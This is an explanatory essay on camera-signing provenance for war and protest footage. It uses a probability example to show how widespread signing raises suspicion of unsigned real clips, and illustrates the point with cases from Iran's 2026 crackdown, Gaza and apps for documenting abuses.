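Suppose 1,000 clips come out of a war in one week, 900 real and 100 fake. If nobody signs anything, a clip picked at random has a 10 percent chance of being fake. Now suppose cameras sign 80 percent of the real clips and nobody can sign a fake. The 720 signed clips are all real, which leaves 280 unsigned clips, 180 real and 100 fake. An unsigned clip now has about a 36 percent chance of being fake, even though the number of fakes hasn't changed.

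In general, if p is the share of fakes and c is the share of real clips with a signature, Bayes' rule gives

P(fake | unsigned) = p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − c))

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) applies this inference to election recordings and adds a detector that catches 90 percent of fakes and wrongly flags 5 percent of real clips. If 30 percent of recordings are fake and nobody signs, an unsigned recording that passes the detector is 96 percent likely to be real. If 90 percent of real recordings are signed, that likelihood falls to 69 percent. Detectors do much worse on war footage. A detector with the error rates of WaveRep, one of the video detectors described earlier, would lower the 36 percent in the first example only to 33 percent.

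Darapaneni and colleagues call the growing suspicion of unsigned footage "a price on not signing" and see it as how provenance works, not as a defect. They expect campaigns to sign every recording they want people to believe. A political party can easily do that, but someone filming a shooting from a window with a borrowed phone cannot.

Signing does reduce total doubt. In the example, the average chance viewers give a real clip of being fake drops from 10 percent to about 7. But all the remaining doubt falls on the one real clip in five that has no signature.

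### Checking the assumptions

The table changes one assumption at a time in the example of 1,000 clips.

| Situation | Real clips unsigned | Fakes unsigned | Fake share of the unsigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody signs | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| Cameras sign 2% of real clips | 882 | 100 | 10% |
| Cameras sign 80% of real clips | 180 | 100 | 36% |
| Same, but platforms strip half the signatures | 540 | 100 | 16% |
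| Same as 80%, but forgers get 10 fakes signed as real | 180 | 90 | 33% |
| Same as 80%, but half the fakes carry a record saying AI made them | 180 | 50 | 22% |
| Same as 80%, but half of all clips are fake | 100 | 500 | 83% |

The second row is closest to the present. Castellanos and Santos write that most content still carries no provenance. Viewers can therefore infer almost nothing about a clip from a missing signature today, and most of the harm to unsigned footage is still only predicted.

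Fakes can be signed too. A Nikon camera, for example, signed an AI picture of a pug. If forgers got ten fakes signed, unsigned footage would seem slightly more credible, but 1.4 percent of the signed clips would be fake and deniers could point to them. If forgers could sign 80 percent of their fakes, viewers would learn nothing from a signature.

AI companies can help people who have no signing camera by marking the footage their tools generate, because marked fakes can then be told apart from unsigned real footage. The benefit is limited, since many fakes will still carry no mark.

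The example's most important weakness is that it treats every unsigned clip alike. Suppose 800 of the clips come from press offices and news agencies that sign everything real, and 200 come from a city where nobody can sign. In each group, 10 percent of the clips are fake. All 80 unsigned clips from the first group are then fake, compared with only 20 of the 200 from the city. The 36 percent is an average across both groups, so it is too low for the first and too high for the second. A viewer who knows a clip came from the city should ignore the missing signature, though forgers may target places with blackouts and raise the share of fakes there.

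Darapaneni and colleagues concede that most voters do not update their beliefs as the model assumes, and think the greater harm is that people feel entitled to disbelieve genuine recordings. Some viewers may simply distrust unsigned footage, much as participants in a study by Feng and colleagues doubted honest media because its credentials were faulty. Feng and colleagues warn that an attacker could exploit this by deliberately damaging credentials, but they did not test how widespread signing affects media that has no credentials.

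### What WITNESS asks for

WITNESS helped develop provenance standards and still supports them, but it objects to making provenance a condition for believing footage. WITNESS's *Tomorrow's Great Digital Divide* (2025) argues that a large share of online content will never have traceable provenance, because old recordings predate the technology and people can use open-source tools that ignore the rules. Governments could also misuse a universal system by requiring people to attach personal information to what they publish.

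The organisation fears that viewers will trust one journalist's picture and not another's because only one of them had the right equipment, and that courts will dismiss evidence of abuses for lacking cryptographic metadata. It presents these as dangers to prevent and cites no court that has done so. Its position has three main parts:

- **Protect the person who records.** Alimardani and Rigot, one of whom works for WITNESS, put safe witnessing first and trust signals second, because a witness who cannot film safely leaves nothing to authenticate.
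- **Keep identity optional.** Provenance should record how someone made a picture, not who made it.
- **Treat provenance as one signal among several.** Fact-checking, forensic analysis and personal experience also count, and nobody should automatically discredit footage without a record.

Setting up ordinary software can put a person's identity into a file's record. Mike Masnick of the technology site Techdirt retells an example from a WITNESS report on C2PA and privacy. A documentary filmmaker installs editing software that supports C2PA because her distributors require it, and enters her name, email address and country. Later she wants to pass footage of corporate wrongdoing to reporters anonymously, and has to worry that the file's record will name her.

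In November 2026 Castellanos and Santos, both at WITNESS, asked whether people need a "right to reality", which would include a right "to be believed". They say it must not create new burdens of proof for those least able to bear them. They ask states and companies to take reasonable steps, such as due diligence and access, and reject letting any government or industry define what is real. A literal right to be believed is unworkable, since viewers can't know that testimony is authentic before somebody checks it, so "a right to a fair check" would be a better name for what they propose.

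### Fragments from Iran

Iran's crackdown in January 2026 shows why WITNESS starts with the person holding the phone. The authorities cut off the internet on 8 January for nearly three weeks. By April, the Human Rights Activists News Agency had confirmed more than 6,700 deaths, according to Alimardani's *The Real Iranian Women Protesters Trump Made Look Synthetic* (2026).

Contacts in Iran sent Alimardani photographs of blood on pavements in Shiraz. The photographs show only the ground, because the photographers could not risk raising a phone. A woman in Tehran watched cleaning crews wash blood from the streets of her neighbourhood and took no pictures. A photograph of pavement has no buildings or signs for a fact-checker to match, so a signed record of place and time would help more than it would for most pictures. But that record could also help convict the photographer if they were stopped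 at a checkpoint.

Some unsigned footage could still be verified. During the blackout, Vahid Online, an anonymous account that passes on videos from Iranians, posted three clips of bodies at the Kahrizak forensic centre near Tehran. Eurovision News Spotlight's *Iran crackdown* (2026) reports that its team verified the clips but not their sound. According to GIJN, a BBC investigation used photographs leaked from a Tehran mortuary to confirm hundreds of likely victims.

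Deniers did not accept this kind of work. Global Voices' *Iran's internet blackout as media event* (2026) describes defenders of the government who called videos fake, old or AI-generated. They demanded impossible proof of each killing but accepted official denials without question. A signature would probably not have persuaded them, but the lack of one would have given them another argument.

### How a sharpened picture helps deniers

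In the last days of December 2025, a protester sat down in a Tehran street in front of security forces on motorbikes. The New Arab's *Video of protester defying police in Iran goes viral* (2025) describes the protester sitting cross-legged with head bowed, facing more than 20 officers, while a crowd behind fled tear gas. People compared the protester to the man who stood in front of tanks near Tiananmen Square in 1989. Iran International's *Tehran's Tank Man* (2025) reports that the outlet had received the video and that the protester was later beaten.

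Alimardani explained what happened next in On the Media's radio interview *An Internet Blackout Hides A Regime's Excesses*. Somebody had filmed from a tall building and zoomed in, so the quality was poor. Somebody else ran a still from the video through a generative AI editing tool, which merged two of the officers into one. A Persian-language Israeli state account shared the edited still, and deniers then dismissed the whole event as an Israeli conspiracy. That was dangerous for imprisoned protesters, whom the authorities were forcing to confess to working for Israel.

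Sharpening software can't recover detail the camera never recorded, so it adds detail that looks likely. On a small, blurred figure this can produce a fused limb or meaningless lettering, which are flaws people look for in AI pictures. People are also more inclined to share the sharper copy, so many may see it before the original. When someone finds the flaw and calls the copy fake, they are right about the copy, but deniers extend the accusation to the original video.

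A still from a protest in Hamadan, in western Iran, was similarly altered within days. Misbar's *Altered and Misleading Footage Circulating From Iranian Protests* (2026) traces a picture posted by the Persian account of Israel's foreign ministry to a genuine video that Farzad Seifikaran, a BBC Persian reporter, had shared on 31 December. In the altered picture, one protester was missing a foot, the writing on the police vests was gibberish, and a jet of water hit two protesters directly. In the video, the two stood in front of a water cannon but were not hit directly. Because the edit changed the event shown, an accurate caption could not have corrected the picture. Seifikaran pointed out the alteration, and readers could compare the picture with the original because the video was public.

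Retouching can also do harm when the people and the photographs are real. On 21 April 2026 Donald Trump shared portraits of eight Iranian women, with a screenshot of a claim that Iran was about to hang them, and asked Iran's leaders to release them. Alimardani found that the portraits were camera photographs with AI-style smoothing and new black backgrounds. Iran's judiciary called the post "fake news". It was largely right about the executions, since only one of the women had a confirmed death sentence, but this let it dismiss the real arrests. The Iranian embassy in South Africa then posted eight openly AI-generated women and asked Trump to save them too. The false claim caused most of the harm, but the retouching made it easier for the embassy to mock the post.

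Alimardani separates AI enhancement, which starts from a real subject, from AI generation, which does not need one. The label "AI" alone does not distinguish between them. The safest practice for a news desk is to publish the untouched original beside any enhanced copy and say what the software changed.

### Saeed Ismail's blanket

Saeed Ismail, the young man in Gaza whose blanket had garbled lettering, shows how much proof an ordinary person may have to provide. A pseudonymous Bluesky account with more than 20,000 followers took words on the blanket such as "pealistic" and "spfcation" for an AI generator's mistakes and suggested that he might be an AI agent. Ismail posted more photographs and a video of the blanket, which his mother had bought at a market before the war. Gizmodo then had him walk around his room on a video call and show the view from the window and his Palestinian identity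 card. GoFundMe, which hosted his appeal, had also verified it. The accuser took down the claim but remained "very skeptical" and declined to give a real name.

The accuser also told Gizmodo that such mistakes happen because people who see feeds that are half synthetic assume that half of everything is synthetic. Under that assumption, once signing is common, an unsigned picture of a real person would have an 83 percent chance of being fake (last row of the table).

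A signature might have shown whether a camera had photographed the blanket, but not whether Ismail was the person asking for money, so he would still have needed the video call and the identity card. WITNESS's principle of recording how footage was made, not who made it, protects anonymous witnesses, but someone raising money has to prove who he is. He should be able to prove it privately to a trusted intermediary, as Ismail did with Gizmodo and GoFundMe, rather than to every stranger who asks.

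The accuser had previously doubted a photograph of another Gazan, Sahar AlAjrami, because her sandals carried the words "HAPPY LUCKY rlorE DNUI". He later found the same sandals in a Libyan shop's listing from June 2022, before AI image generators became widely available. That listing was better evidence than anything AlAjrami could have said about her sandals.

### Apps for people who record abuses

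Three free apps are designed to give witnesses some of the benefits of a signing camera. WITNESS and the Guardian Project began the work that became ProofMode. The non-profit Horizontal makes Tella, and the International Bar Association set up eyeWitness to Atrocities.

| App | What it records with the picture | During a shutdown | During a phone search |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofMode | A hash, a signature, the time and device details, with location and network data optional | Signs offline, but an outside timestamp has to wait | Offers little concealment, since pictures may sit in the ordinary gallery |
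| Tella | Optional time, location and device details | Keeps encrypted files until the user can send them to a chosen group | Hides files outside the gallery, can pose as a calculator, and can delete them quickly |
| eyeWitness to Atrocities | A hash, the time, the location and nearby phone masts and Wi-Fi networks | Keeps encrypted files until the user can upload them | Stores pictures in its own locked gallery |

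ProofMode users can share a picture with its proof, and anyone who receives them can check that neither has changed. The eyeWitness organisation instead keeps uploaded originals on its own server and records who has handled them, so that lawyers can account for them in court. In 2018 a military court in the Democratic Republic of Congo convicted two militia commanders in a case that included photographs taken with the eyeWitness app.

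None of these records proves that a scene was real. A phone's owner can feed false location data to an app, just as the owner of an ordinary computer can tamper with a C2PA program. The records are most useful when they match something outside the phone, such as a satellite image or another person's video.

Someone also has to install the app before the event, and a disguised app may still expose its owner to a guard who recognises it or demands the passcode. Alimardani and Rigot therefore want tools designed to handle searches and confiscation as well as forgery. Keeping copies elsewhere also helps, and WITNESS publishes a guide to backing up a phone without the internet or a computer. Alimardani told On the Media that during the January blackout, the satellite service Starlink was the only way that documentation was getting out, and that few Iranians could afford a receiver.

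Apple's design meets several of WITNESS's wishes. Gregory praises it for offering anonymity and for working offline and without location data. But a witness who blurs protesters' faces in the ordinary photograph cannot safely publish the Reference Image, because it still shows the faces.

### The reply from supporters of provenance

*The Generative AI Paradox* (2026) argues that provenance can raise confidence in verified content without labelling everything else. It recommends starting where authenticity matters most (official announcements, major news, election information and evidence) and accepting that the rest of the internet will stay noisy.

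The two-group example supports this for official announcements. If every government video carried a signature, an unsigned one would deserve suspicion, but that would be no reason to doubt a bystander's clip. The argument is weaker for evidence, because lawyers and journalists use footage both from police forces that can sign it and from protesters who cannot. A court that came to expect signatures on police footage would have to remember not to expect them from protesters.

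Supporters can also point out that deniers don't need a signing system to dismiss real footage, as they did with the bogus heatmaps that anlen and Alimardani examined. Keeping cameras from signing would not have protected the Niloofar Square photographs from denial, and it would have deprived other photographers of a defence.

Young and colleagues already accept much of WITNESS's case. They acknowledge that secure provenance won't always be possible, and want the industry to work on media literacy and how provenance is displayed, so that viewers don't discredit genuine media that lacks it. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* says that missing credentials leave a file's origin unresolved, and favors records that people can inspect and challenge rather than a badge. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether viewers will mistake "unresolved" for "fake".

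### What could bring the two sides together

A newsroom can vouch for a witness's clip without naming the witness. C2PA allows someone to add a signed record to an existing file, so an editor could attach a statement that the newsroom had spoken to the person who filmed it and confirmed where it was filmed. But if newsrooms did this for 90 of the 180 real unsigned clips in the first example, fakes would make up 53 percent of the clips still without a record. Vouching helps some witnesses but leaves the rest worse off, so it cannot replace a sensible way of showing unsigned footage.

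Platforms should therefore show no warning when a record is missing. If they say anything, they should explain how common signing is for that kind of source. Viewers would learn much more from "Few phones in this area can sign video" than from "unverified". Platforms could also keep the records that cameras attach, since viewers otherwise can't tell whether a clip was never signed or a platform removed its record.

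Nobody seems to have tested whether such a note works. Researchers could show people feeds of war clips in which none, a fifth or four-fifths of the real clips are signed. Every feed would include the same unsigned clips, some real and some fake. Half the participants would see a note saying that people in the place shown could not sign. If belief in the real unsigned clips fell as signing spread and the note did not restore it, WITNESS would be right that signing harms people who can't sign, even with careful display. If belief held steady or the note restored it, supporters could expand signing with much less worry. The researchers would also need to check that the note did not make the unsigned fakes equally believable, because a forger can also claim to have filmed in a blackout.
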